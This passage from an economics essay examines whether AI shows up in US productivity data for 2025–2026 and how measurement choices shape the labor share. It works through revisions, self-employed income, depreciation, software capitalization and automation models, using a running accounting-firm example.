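In a later version of the working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the method to computer hardware and software. Their corrected level of TFP was 11.3 percent above the official one at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017, and they kept this result in the published 2021 article. By this measure, official figures missed about 0.3 percentage points of TFP growth a year between those dates. AI was still a small part of this. Companies invested $26 billion to $39 billion in AI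 in 2016, and each of those dollars would have had to come with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment to explain the whole slowdown in GDP growth.

The method works only if share prices are about right. If investors are overpaying for shares in AI companies today, the method would count the excess as productive assets. The theory is also easy to misuse because it fits both weak productivity early in an AI boom and strong productivity later, so neither supports it without separate evidence of the hidden investment.

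An extreme case in the 2018 paper is closer to a full shift of production to AI. If businesses use hidden assets mostly to build more hidden assets, productivity statistics become less useful. This could happen if AI systems spent most of their time improving procedures for other AI systems.

### American productivity in 2025 and 2026

Labor productivity in American businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020. Output grew by 4.9 percent and hours did not change. The first estimate had been 3.6 percent.

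Nearly all of the revision came from output. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised output growth by 1.2 percentage points and lowered the growth of hours by 0.1 points, following BEA's upward revision of GDP growth (Mutikani, 2026, *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*). Reporting growth at an annual rate also makes a quarterly change look about four times as large as it is. The revised data put output per hour 1.2 percent above the previous quarter, compared with the 0.9 percent implied by the first estimate. That 0.3 percent correction to the level was enough to make the quarter's productivity growth the fastest in six years.

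The second quarter's figure also rose after publication. It was 1.4 percent in August, when Indeed Hiring Lab, the jobs website's research arm, wrote about it. The estimate of growth over a full year rose much less, from 2.1 percent in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4 percent.

| Period | First estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026, annual rate | 1.4% | 2.1% |
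| Third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

Productivity growth figures for single quarters are unreliable even when they aren't revised. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.6 percent in the last quarter of 2025 and 0.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 (Musalem, 2026, *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality*). Someone looking for AI's effect in the quarterly data could have concluded in the spring that there was none and in the autumn that it was very large, although growth over the four quarters averaged an ordinary 2.4 percent.

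Longer periods are a better guide. Productivity has grown by 2.3 percent a year since late 2019, up from 1.5 percent in the previous business cycle and close to the average of 2.2 percent since 1947. After almost seven years, output per hour is about 5 percent higher than it would have been at the previous cycle's pace.

Alberto Musalem, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, said in May that his staff saw a 25 percent chance that the economy was in a period of high productivity growth. That estimate uses data up to the first quarter, so it would probably be higher now. John Williams, who heads the New York Fed, called it "extraordinarily difficult" to identify such shifts as they happen, according to Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026). Musalem recalls that the Federal Reserve overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s, which helped inflation take hold.

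### Whether AI is behind the pickup

In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues find that AI has had only a small effect on American productivity so far, and they attribute most of the recent pickup to factors that predate generative AI. The timing supports this, because the business cycle with the faster average growth began three years before ChatGPT came out. They also find small and mixed effects on jobs, with some evidence of an effect on people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. They expect large and lasting productivity gains eventually, and think most of the change in the labor market is still to come.

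Musalem dates the upswing later, from 2023, and attributes it mostly to companies investing in automation as labor and other costs rose. He considers AI a plausible contributor but probably not the only one. His explanation would still matter for how important people are as workers, because older kinds of automation can also replace human hours.

Brynjolfsson thinks AI's contribution is already visible. He estimated in February that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025, almost twice the average of the past decade, and wrote that the United States was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase". Fortune (2026) reported that he pointed to a revision that cut 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000 while GDP kept growing at a healthy pace. Productivity must have been higher if fewer workers produced the same output.

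His arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. The revision removed about 400,000 of roughly 160 million jobs, which changes productivity by only about a quarter of a percent. Growth then slowed in the two quarters around his announcement. The strong third quarter of 2026 fits his account better, but in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026), Matthew Martin of the consultancy Oxford Economics attributed it to investment in equipment and research, and to workers staying in their jobs long enough to get better at them. He didn't mention AI, though some of that equipment and research is presumably for AI.

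The information industry, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centers, seems a more promising place to look. Its output per worker rose by 13.7 percent in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.17 percent in the whole economy. The St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026) presents this as a possible early sign of AI's effect. But the industry's productivity has grown by an average of 7.68 percent a year since 2010, compared with 1.22 percent for the whole economy. The gap in percentage points has widened, but the industry's productivity grew about 6.3 times as fast as the economy's in both periods.

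Data centers also complicate the comparison because they need few workers. Renting out more computing raises their industry's output per worker even if AI helps none of its employees. The accounting firm's AI supplier has the same effect, with $1 million of value added from 2,000 hours of work, or $500 an hour.

Productivity gains are clearer in studies of particular tasks and companies than in the national figures. Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy, but a gain of about 30 percent in two specific uses (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*). At the industry level, AI is associated with higher productivity and lower use of inputs in Highfill and Samuels's baseline model, although the results are less robust under a different assumption about timing. National growth can remain ordinary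 despite such gains if few companies have them, or if the workers they free up move to less productive jobs, as the accountants did.

Output can grow while hours stay flat if AI does more of the work or if it makes workers more effective. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose by 2.6 percent and hours by 0.2 percent, a pattern that Hiring Lab has suggested may partly reflect AI. But hours would also stay flat if few additional people were available to work, and older kinds of automation could still raise output. On present evidence, the Federal Reserve economists have the stronger case, though they did most of their analysis in June, before the third-quarter figures came out.

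Surveys of how companies use AI give more direct evidence about replacement. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) surveys American executives and attributes the gains from AI mainly to new products and higher demand, and less to cost cutting. Measured gains were smaller than executives believed. According to a column about the survey published by the Japanese research institute RIETI, the near-term effect on total employment is small. Larger companies account for more of the reductions, and work is shifting from routine clerical jobs to skilled technical ones.

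## How the labor share is calculated and what it assigns to capital

Productivity figures compare output with the hours people work, but they leave out who receives the income from that output. The labor share measures this more directly. In its simplest form, it is

labor share = income from work ÷ total income

Any income that does not count as income from work counts as capital income. AI systems don't receive wages, so the labor share should fall when they replace paid staff. How far it falls depends on how statisticians classify income that could count as either labor or capital income, and on who receives the money that used to pay the staff.

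### Several labor shares from one year's accounts

Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, works through the choices in classifying income with American data for 2019, when GDP was $21.5 trillion. Employees received $11.4 trillion in wages, bonuses and benefits, which is labor income by any definition. Corporate profits, rent and interest clearly belong to capital. Two items could be counted as either labor or capital income. One is $1.6 trillion of proprietors' income, which people earn from unincorporated businesses they own and run. The other is $1.5 trillion of production taxes, such as sales and property taxes, after subtracting subsidies.

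| Treatment | Calculation ($ billion) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' pay divided by GDP | 11,448 ÷ 21,521 | 53% |
| Same, leaving out production taxes | 11,448 ÷ 20,041 | 57% |
| Same, also leaving out proprietors' income | 11,448 ÷ 18,487 | 62% |
| Same, also leaving out depreciation | 11,448 ÷ 15,007 | 76% |
| Leaving out production taxes and counting all proprietors' income as pay | 13,002 ÷ 20,041 | 65% |

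*Calculated from Karabarbounis's figures for the United States in 2019.*

Leaving an item out of the total has the same effect as dividing it between labor and capital in the same proportions as everything else. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American labor share, instead assigns some taxes entirely to capital. Suppose a restaurant has $100 left after paying its suppliers. It spends $50 on wages and $10 on taxes on its building and delivery vans, and the owner keeps $40. BLS assigns the $10 to capital, so the labor share is 50 percent. Karabarbounis would leave the tax out of the total, which gives 50/90, or 56 percent. He reasons that a restaurant with more staff needs a bigger building and more vans, so the tax is partly a cost of employing people.

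Depreciation is the wear on buildings, equipment and software. Owners can't consume the money they need to replace worn-out machines, so a labor share that excludes depreciation better shows how much workers and owners can each consume. Karabarbounis still prefers to include depreciation, partly because statisticians have to estimate it and often get it wrong.

Whether to subtract depreciation matters more with AI because AI chips need replacing often. The accounting firm's AI supplier has value added of $1 million and pays $0.1 million in wages, so its labor share is 10 percent. If $0.5 million of its operating surplus only covers replacing chips, its labor share after depreciation is 20 percent. As businesses use more computers and software, the usual labor share, which is measured before depreciation, falls even if owners have no more to spend than before.

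### The income of the self-employed

An Uber driver's earnings pay partly for the driving and partly for the use of the car, but the tax authorities see only the total. Economists divide such income in two main ways. The equal-wage method assumes that self-employed people earn the same for their work as employees do, and treats the rest of their income as capital income. The equal-share method assumes that labor's share of income is the same in their businesses as elsewhere.

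BLS uses the equal-wage method. Karabarbounis finds that the American labor share fell by 9.3 percentage points between 1946 and 2022 under a close variant of that method, and by 6.5 points under the equal-share method. The choice of method therefore accounts for about 30 percent of the larger decline. In 2013, Elsby, Hobijn and Sahin similarly attributed about a third of the decline in the official series to BLS increasingly understating what self-employed people earn from their work.

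Karabarbounis prefers the equal-share method because he sees no reason why being unincorporated should change how a business uses labor and equipment. That reasoning is sensible for the past, but the method could hide a shift to AI. Suppose the accounting firm's profit goes to ten partners, who each work 2,000 hours a year. At $50 an hour, their work is worth $1 million in total. After the firm replaces most of its staff and keeps its fees the same, the partners' income rises from $2 million to $6 million. The equal-wage method still counts $1 million as labor income, while the equal-share method, using the 62 percent from 2019, counts $3.7 million.

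The combined labor share of the firm and its AI supplier is then 34 percent with the equal-wage method and 65 percent with the equal-share method. The equal-share method counts more than half of the partners' gain from AI as income from work, although they work no more than before. The equal-wage method, which the BLS uses, is therefore better for tracking AI, even though it has exaggerated the decline in the labor share.

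### Owners' salaries and stock options

Corporations avoid this problem in principle, because owners who work for their own company can pay themselves a salary, but American tax law gives many of them a reason to take profit instead. An S corporation pays no corporate income tax, and its owners report its profits on their personal tax returns. After a 1986 tax reform, more businesses chose this form, and their owners increasingly took as profit what they could have taken as salary.

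Smith, Yagan, Zidar and Zwick measured the effect of such relabeling on the labor share. Zidar and Zwick conclude that it explains about a third of the decline, according to the economist Jared Bernstein in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?* Most of the missing labor income is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owners are often the people doing the work. Karabarbounis summarizes the research as showing an effect of around 1 percentage point. The two figures agree if the decline is about 3 points, which is plausible for a shorter period than the one Karabarbounis studies.

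Accounting is one of these professional services. Suppose an accounting firm is an S corporation, and its owners, who also work there, cut their own salaries by a total of $1 million and take the money as profit. The firm's pay falls from $7 million to $6 million and its labor share falls from 78 to 67 percent, although nobody works less or earns less and the firm has not bought any AI.

Stock-based pay can distort the figures in either direction. The accounts include it only when employees report it as ordinary taxable income, which may be years after they did the work. The accounts never include incentive stock options, because the tax authorities treat the gains as capital gains. Karabarbounis cites an estimate by Eisfeldt, Falato and Xiaolan that between a third and a half of stock options are of this kind.

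Suppose an AI company gives an engineer options worth $1 million, and three years later, after the share price has risen, she makes $5 million by exercising them. The accounts record no pay from the options in the year she receives them. They record the $5 million as pay in the year she exercises them if they are ordinary options, but not if they are incentive options. A boom in AI shares could therefore raise the recorded labor share as employees cash in ordinary options, even while AI was replacing workers elsewhere.

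### Housing, government and software

The official BLS series covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three-quarters of GDP. It leaves out the government and owner-occupied housing, which GDP counts as the rent homeowners would otherwise pay. Almost all income from housing is capital income. The accounts record no profit for the government, so its value added consists of pay and depreciation.

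| Measure | Change in trend, 1946–2022 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Whole economy, equal-share method | −6.5 |
| Whole economy, equal-wage method | −9.3 |
| Equal-share method, without housing | −4.5 |
| Equal-share method, without government | −8.4 |
| Equal-share method, with an estimated return on government assets | −5.1 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 |

*Each figure is the median of four ways of estimating the trend, from Karabarbounis.*

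Every version of the labor share shows a decline, but the largest decline is twice the smallest. The timing also differs. From 1971 to 1995, the whole-economy measure using the equal-share method fell by 1.6 points per decade, while the corporate measure hardly changed. From 1996 to 2022, the whole-economy measure fell by 1.8 points per decade and the corporate measure by 3.3.

The BLS series leaves out the government, which matters if AI takes over office work there. When the benefits office replaced most of its clerks, its payroll fell from $5 million to $1 million. The BLS series would exclude that $4 million drop and include only the AI supplier's $1 million in new sales. A whole-economy measure would also include the drop in pay.

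The labor share also depends on whether software and research count as running costs or as investment. BEA used to treat both as running costs, but it has counted software as investment since 1999 and research since 2013, and it has revised earlier years to match. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods and pays $60 million in wages, including $10 million to programmers who write software for the company's own use. If the software is a running cost, value added is $100 million and the labor share is 60 percent. Counting it as investment raises value added to $110 million and lowers the labor share to about 55 percent, although wages are unchanged.

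Koh, Santaeulalia-Llopis and Zheng concluded in 2020 that counting software and research as investment explains the whole decline in the American labor share. They found no long-run fall under the older definition. Karabarbounis thinks BEA is right to count them this way, because software and research bring their owners income in later years. He also doubts that measurement quirks can explain a decline that appears in most large economies.

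The two positions can be reconciled. If companies own far more software than they used to, more of the income from production goes to owners, and the labor share should fall. The older definition removes that change from the figures, and it would do the same with AI models, whose training counts as research. Korinek and McKelvey estimated the computing used for training at $110 billion in 2025. Counting that amount as investment lowers the ratio of employees' pay to GDP by just under 0.2 percentage points.

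Some economists subtract all investment from total income before calculating the labor share. In an example from Karabarbounis, an economy produces $100, of which workers receive $60 and companies invest $20. The usual labor share is 60 percent, but without investment it is 60/80, or 75 percent. This measure would be a poor guide during an AI boom. If companies put all their profits into data centers, the labor share would look high even as they bought machines that might later replace their workers.

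### Where AI's earnings go

The national accounts have no separate entry for income from AI. When AI replaces workers, the money that would have paid their wages mostly becomes operating surplus, at the business using the AI or at its supplier, unless clients receive it through lower prices. Some of the money also goes to engineers at AI companies, data center technicians and the electricians who wire the data centers. Their pay counts as labor income even though their work helps produce AI.

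Operating surplus combines many kinds of income. In 2019, the US accounts listed $3.5 trillion of depreciation, $2.5 trillion of corporate profits, $0.7 trillion of rental income and $0.5 trillion of interest. These categories distinguish types of payment but don't separate the return on AI from the return on a truck, an office building or a monopoly.

An economist could try to separate them by estimating what a company's ordinary equipment should earn. After the accounting firm replaced its staff and kept its fees, its operating surplus was $6 million. Suppose its offices and computers are worth $10 million and should earn 15 percent a year, or $1.5 million, to cover wear and a normal return. Some of the remaining $4.5 million may come from the firm's reputation or client list, and some from rivals not yet having bought the same AI service. If competition later cut the firm's profit by $4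 million, the AI would still be doing exactly the same work, so it would be odd to say that it had stopped earning that money.

The surplus can also appear in an industry that has not replaced any workers. When the firm's only client was the furniture maker, lower accounting fees raised the furniture maker's value added from $30 million to $34 million. If the furniture maker pays $18 million in wages, its labor share falls from 60 to 53 percent. Someone studying industry tables might then look for robots in the furniture factory, even though the accounting firm is where jobs were lost.

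The AI industry employs few people for its size. Korinek and McKelvey's estimates for 2025 imply that human labor received about $11 billion, or 4 percent, of the $262 billion that AI production generated before paying for that labor. Labor's average share between 1987 and 2021 was about 82 percent in professional and business services and 43 percent in the information industry. If labor had received the same share of income from AI production as in the rest of the economy, the national labor share would have been about 0.4 percentage points higher. This estimate covers only the production of AI, not the jobs AI replaced elsewhere, and depends on Korinek and McKelvey's rough assumption about labor costs.

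Some income from AI may not appear in the statistics of the country where it was developed. American multinationals often transfer patents and software to subsidiaries in low-tax countries, which then record the profits. Guvenen and colleagues, whose work Karabarbounis cites, reassigned such profits to the United States and found that the American labor share had fallen by almost one additional percentage point between 1987 and 2008. An AI company could transfer the rights to its models in the same way.

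### The accounting firm's labor share

Suppose again that the accounting firm is a corporation whose owners don't work there. The table combines the figures for the firm and its AI supplier, but excludes the supplier when it is abroad.

| Case | Pay ($ million) | Value added ($ million) | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 7.0 | 9 | 78% |
| AI service, fees unchanged | 2.1 | 9 | 23% |
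| AI service, fees cut to $6 million | 2.1 | 5 | 42% |
| Foreign AI service, fees unchanged | 2.0 | 8 | 25% |
| AI system bought outright, fees unchanged | 2.1 | 10 | 21% |

The firm's staff lose $5 million in pay in every case. With an American AI service, the labor share falls by 54 percentage points if fees stay the same, but by only 36 points if competition lowers them. The fall is smaller because lower fees reduce value added, so the same pay makes up a larger share of it.

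The higher labor share after the fee cut doesn't mean that the remaining accountants are better off or that AI does less of the work. The national labor share also depends on what clients do with the $4 million they save. Suppose they spend it in restaurants that pay 75 percent of their value added in wages, about the average for hotels and restaurants. Ignoring what the restaurants buy from other businesses, restaurant pay rises by $3 million. The combined labor share for accounting and restaurants is then $5.1 million out of $9 million, or 57 percent.

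If the foreign supplier charged $4 million instead of $1 million, the firm's value added would fall to $5 million and the labor share at home would be 40 percent. The country would lose the same jobs and more income than with the cheaper service, yet its labor share would be higher.

Buying the AI system outright gives the lowest labor share because investment raises value added in the year of purchase. The firm would later record depreciation on the system, but this would not change the usual labor share. A labor share that subtracts depreciation from value added would rise as the system wore out.

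### Where the American figures stand

The labor share of nonfarm business output was 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. It had been 53.7 percent in the first quarter and had peaked at 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 (Phillips 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*).

A second figure is lower still. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts employees' pay at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income (GDI) in the third quarter, citing data from the Commerce Department, BEA's parent agency. GDI is GDP calculated from the income side.

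| | BLS labor share | Employees' share of GDI |
|---|---|---|
| Income from work | Employees' pay plus estimated pay of the self-employed | Employees' pay only |
| Total | Nonfarm business output | All income from production, including government, farms and housing |
| Highest level | 66.2% (late 1960) | 58.4% (1970) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 52.7% | 49.6% |

The two measures differ partly because BLS adds an estimate of labor income for the self-employed. BLS also leaves out housing, which raises the labor share because housing brings in a lot of income but little pay. Leaving out the government lowers the share, because the accounts record most of the government's value added as pay.

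News reports often confuse the two measures. *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (EconoTimes, 2026) and Phillips's headline both call the BLS figure a share of national income, and *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) calls it a share of GDP. The BLS figure fell by 0.1 points from the second quarter to the third, but comparing its second-quarter value, 52.8 percent, with the third-quarter GDI figure would make the fall look like more than 3 points.

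The annual record for the GDI measure, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*, begins in 1929, when the labor share was 49.5 percent. International Business Times overlooks 1929 when it describes 2026 as on track to be the first year since records began in which workers receive less than half. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) more accurately calls 2026 potentially the only such year since 1929.

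The recent fall of 1.3 points in the employees' share of GDI, from 50.9 percent in 2025 to 49.6 percent, is plausible given the profits BEA has published. Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter and by $206 billion in the third, both at annual rates. Together, these increases equal about 1.8 percent of a GDP of roughly $33 trillion.

It is less certain that the share has dropped below half, because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) revises these data substantially. BEA put the 2024 share at 51.9 percent in December 2025 but had lowered it to 51.4 percent by September 2026. An upward revision of the same size would put the latest quarter just above half. Revisions of this size cannot explain the longer decline, since the share was 56.6 percent in 2000 and 53.3 percent in 2019.

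The labor share can fall while pay rises, because it falls whenever output per hour grows faster than real hourly pay. Over the year to the third quarter, hourly pay in nonfarm businesses rose by 4.2 percent, or 0.7 percent after consumer price inflation, while output per hour rose by 2.4 percent. If the prices businesses charged had risen as fast as consumer prices, these figures would imply that the labor share fell by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points. Meanwhile, nonfinancial corporations' profit per unit of output rose by 18.7 percent.

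### Other countries

Karabarbounis finds that the labor share has fallen in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies, including the United States, Germany, Japan, China and Mexico. The exceptions are Britain, Brazil and Russia. Across 57 countries that produce 85 percent of world GDP, the labor share fell by an average of 2.6 percentage points between 1995 and 2019, weighted by the size of each economy. These data end before generative AI came into wide use.

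Mexico's labor share has mostly been around 40 percent and Britain's between 54 and 60 percent, but levels are hard to compare between countries because many countries' accounts do not list the income of the self-employed separately. Economists then have to substitute the profits of all unincorporated private businesses, even though some of these businesses already pay their owners a wage.

AI could make national labor shares even harder to compare, because it can replace workers in one country while its earnings go to another. If British accounting firms replaced staff with an American AI service, Britain would lose the wages. The service's revenue would count as American exports, and at the pay rates in the running example, 90 percent of the value added would be operating surplus. The American labor share would fall slightly, even though no American had lost a job.

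## What a falling labor share does and does not show

If AI took over most production, the labor share would probably fall eventually. Before that, it could hold steady or even rise, because the people still needed might earn a great deal. The labor share can also fall for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in the United States for two decades before ChatGPT.

### How easily machines replace people

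Adding machines can raise or lower the labor share, depending on how easily they replace people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which businesses increase their capital per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of capital. In the standard model, this elasticity, s, is constant and businesses compete, so that

labor income ÷ capital income = c × (L/K)^((s−1)/s)

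where L is labor, K is capital and c is a constant.

Suppose the labor share is 60 percent, so labor receives 1.5 times as much income as capital, and capital per worker then quadruples. If the elasticity is 2, the exponent is ½, so the ratio of labor income to capital income halves to 0.75 and the labor share falls to 43 percent. If the elasticity is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio quadruples to 6 and the labor share rises to 86 percent.

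| Elasticity | New labor share | Output per worker | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86% | +43% | +104% |
| 1 | 60% | +74% | +74% |
| 2 | 43% | +96% | +40% |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 27% | +120% | no change |

*Effects of quadrupling capital per worker, starting from a labor share of 60 percent.*

When the elasticity is low, extra machines are of little use without people, so people become a bottleneck and their pay rises. Suppose AI can prepare every tax return, but the law requires a licensed accountant to sign each one. The accounting firm cuts its staff's hours from 140,000 to 28,000, but rival firms bid licensed accountants' pay up to about $246 an hour. The firm then pays $6.9 million in wages and its AI supplier pays $0.1 million, for a total of $7 million out of their combined value added of $9 million. The labor share is therefore 78 percent, the same as when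 people did all the work.

The labor share is also a poor guide to what would happen if everyone stopped working. In a competitive economy, a share of 43 percent means that losing 1 percent of workers would cut output by about 0.43 percent. In the example with an elasticity of 2, losing all the workers would cut output by 67 percent, while with an elasticity of 0.5 it would stop production entirely.

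Economists disagree about the actual elasticity. Most older studies put it below one, according to Karabarbounis, while some recent ones, including his work with Brent Neiman, put it above one. He favors the higher estimates, partly because studies of individual companies miss the effects of competition between them. Suppose, for example, that the accounting firm never changes its methods, but a new company with no staff takes half its clients, charging the same fees and making similar purchases. The firm's value added falls to $4.5 million and its pay to $3.5 million, while the new company has value added of $4.5 million and no payroll. Their combined labor share is 39 percent, half what the firm's was, although neither company has replaced a worker with a machine.

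Pay can rise while the labor share falls, as happens in the table when the elasticity is 2. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows the same result in a model economy where labor receives 53 percent of income and AI 21 percent. A 10 percent increase in AI in that model lowers the labor share by about half a percentage point but raises the real wage.

Autor and Kausik (2026) argue in *Resolving the automation paradox* that a falling labor share is more likely to raise wages than to lower them. They estimate that in the United States and 11 other industrialized countries, the labor share is above the level that would maximize wages. They calculate that the labor share's decline accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019.

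In a simplified example, pay rises at first as the labor share falls, but then declines. Suppose a worker with 10 units of capital produces 10^(1−b), where b is the labor share, and automation lowers b. At a labor share of 60 percent, the worker produces 2.5 and earns 1.5. At 43 percent, output is 3.7 and pay is 1.6. At 20 percent, output is 6.3, but pay falls to 1.3.

### Displacement and new tasks

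The elasticity formula describes what happens when businesses install more machines for jobs that machines can already do. AI also lets machines do jobs they couldn't do before. This lowers the constant c in the formula, which reduces the labor share for a given amount of capital and labor, whatever the elasticity.

In a 2018 model, summarized in *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat production as a set of tasks. When machines take over a task, they displace the people who did it, which reduces demand for labor. But automation also makes production cheaper, which raises output and increases demand for people in the remaining tasks. Businesses may also create new tasks that people do better than machines.

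Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, each receiving 1 percent of spending, and people do 60 of them. The labor share is 60 percent. If machines take over 10 of those tasks, it falls to 50 percent. If 10 new tasks for people then replace 10 old ones that machines did, the labor share returns to 60 percent, even though machines have taken over a sixth of people's original tasks. The people who lost the old tasks may not be the ones who got the new ones.

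Acemoglu and Restrepo later studied American regions that adopted robots. One additional robot per thousand workers reduced the proportion of people with jobs by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, which suggests that displacement was the stronger force there.

In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labor share dips as businesses adopt AI, then settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. The simulation assumes that new tasks are as productive as the automated ones, so these figures illustrate the range and are not forecasts.

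The task model is difficult to test with the labor share because the national accounts do not list tasks. Karabarbounis notes that some researchers use the labor share to measure displacement. That is reasonable for some purposes, but it cannot show that displacement caused the share to fall. Data on robots or routine jobs provide a more independent test.

The model also doesn't guarantee that people will get the new tasks. If AI can learn any kind of work, it can learn the new kinds too.

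### When AI can do every kind of work

Restrepo (2025) examines this case in *We Won't be Missed*. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do all economically valuable work with a finite amount of computing, and assumes that the supply of computing grows without limit. He discloses that he was on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic when he wrote the chapter.

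Restrepo uses "bottleneck work" for work that has to expand for the economy to keep growing, such as producing food and energy. He calls the rest, such as crafts or hospitality, "supplementary work". Businesses eventually automate all bottleneck work, because an economy that relied on a fixed number of people for any of it would stop growing. They may leave some supplementary work to people, since computing power is more valuable elsewhere.

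Wages then depend on how much computing a person's work saves. Suppose it takes 10 units of computing to do an hour of an accountant's work, and each unit could otherwise produce $5 of output. The accountant earns $50 an hour, because AI would be cheaper at any higher wage. People doing supplementary work earn less than it would cost to automate that work, since otherwise businesses would automate it.

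The labor share falls because computing keeps growing while the number of people does not. Suppose all workers together can do as much work as 1,000 units of computing. If the economy has 1,000 units of computing, labor receives 50 percent of income. With 9,000 units it receives 10 percent, and with 99,000 units 1 percent. The accountant earns $50 an hour in all three cases. But while the economy would collapse today if half of all people stopped working, output in Restrepo's AGI world would barely fall, which is what his title refers to.

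Restrepo's own figures put that world a long way off. He estimates the capacity of the world's computers at about 10^21 operations a second, citing a 2023 source, and his lowest figure for a human brain is 10^15. Eight billion brains would therefore have about 8,000 times the capacity of all the computers. This is a rough guide, because computing capacity has grown since 2023 and an AI system may need far less computing than a brain for a task such as filling in a tax form.

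Restrepo also argues that total wages would be no lower than before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could leave the AI economy, produce things the old way and earn their old wages. This argument fails if production also needs something scarce, such as land, because the group would have to outbid AI businesses for it. Restrepo replies that the combined income from wages and land would still rise, but people who own no land could still lose income.

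Even if workers gain as a group, some can lose. Restrepo expects wages to change gradually when a shortage of computing limits automation, but when AI's abilities are the limit, pay can drop suddenly as soon as AI can do the last task that a group of workers depends on.

In *Discussion*, a published response to the chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) dispute several of these assumptions. Sports, like the human concerts in Forethought's essay, may need people however much computing is available. Restrepo's model also leaves out people's tendency to spend more of their income on things like health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Enough spending on human workers could keep the labor share well above zero. A few irreplaceable jobs would not be enough, because labor's share still shrinks toward zero if the value of human work has a ceiling and output does not.

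Thompson and colleagues are also less confident that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's workers already benefit from partial automation. Automation has historically lowered wages when it took over workers' most expert tasks. Restrepo's wage predictions also assume that workers are paid what they contribute, but the owners of AI companies might gain enough political power to pay them less.

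Their last objection is that computing may not keep getting cheaper. Annual improvement in ordinary processors slowed from 52 percent in 1994–2003 to 4 percent in 2015–2018. They also cite an estimate that people would remain cheaper than AI for many visual tasks for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year. But Korinek and McKelvey found that the price of a given level of AI performance has recently fallen by about 94 percent a year, which weakens the objection. Slower growth in computing would also delay Restrepo's result rather than prevent it, unless growth stopped altogether.

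### Rival explanations for the American decline

Most of the decline in the American labor share happened before generative AI. *Labor share of economic growth hits new low* (Scheid, 2026) gives averages of 62.4 percent for the 1980s, 61.7 percent for the 1990s and 55.5 percent since 2020. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes. A chart published by Phillips shows that the share was mostly between 54 and 57 percent by the 2010s.

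One possible cause is that companies have raised their markups, the amount by which prices exceed costs. Suppose the accounting firm raises its fees by 10 percent and loses no clients. Its sales rise to $11 million and its value added to $10 million, while pay stays at $7 million. Its labor share falls from 78 to 70 percent, even if it uses no AI.

Estimates of how much markups have risen vary widely. Karabarbounis cites a study by De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger that found an increase from about 20 to 60 percent over 40 years. On its own, that increase would cut a labor share of 60 percent to about 45 percent, a fall roughly twice as large as the actual one since the 1980s. Karabarbounis believes markups have risen, but not by that much. In earlier work, he and Neiman attributed about half of the worldwide decline in the labor share to markups and half to cheaper capital goods.

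A related explanation is the growth of very large companies, which tend to pay a smaller share of their income in wages. Their growth could reflect market power or better technology. AI could contribute to either, so evidence that large companies caused the decline in labor's share would not rule out AI.

Globalization and weaker unions explain the international pattern less well. If rich countries had simply moved labor-intensive production to poorer ones, the labor share should have risen in the poorer countries, but it fell in many of them too. It also fell in parts of Europe where collective bargaining remained common, such as Austria, Belgium and Scandinavia. Globalization could still have contributed by making imported machines cheaper.

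Karabarbounis considers technology the most plausible underlying cause of the falling labor share, though he says economists have reached no strong consensus. Quality-adjusted American prices of computers and electronics fell by 52 percent between 2001 and 2021, while food prices rose by 59 percent. If he is right, the long decline may be evidence of automation by technologies older than AI.

The labor share may also change because of structural changes that affect the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy. *The R\*–Labor Share Nexus* (Cho and Williams, 2026) shows this link in a simple model.

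The business cycle matters for the most recent fall in the labor share. Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026), in *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, find that since the pandemic the share has responded to the cycle much as it did in earlier periods, and that the effect of activity moving between industries has also been similar. Richard Audoly told Scheid that the share seemed to be falling across all industries. A new effect of AI would more likely have begun in the industries that use it most.

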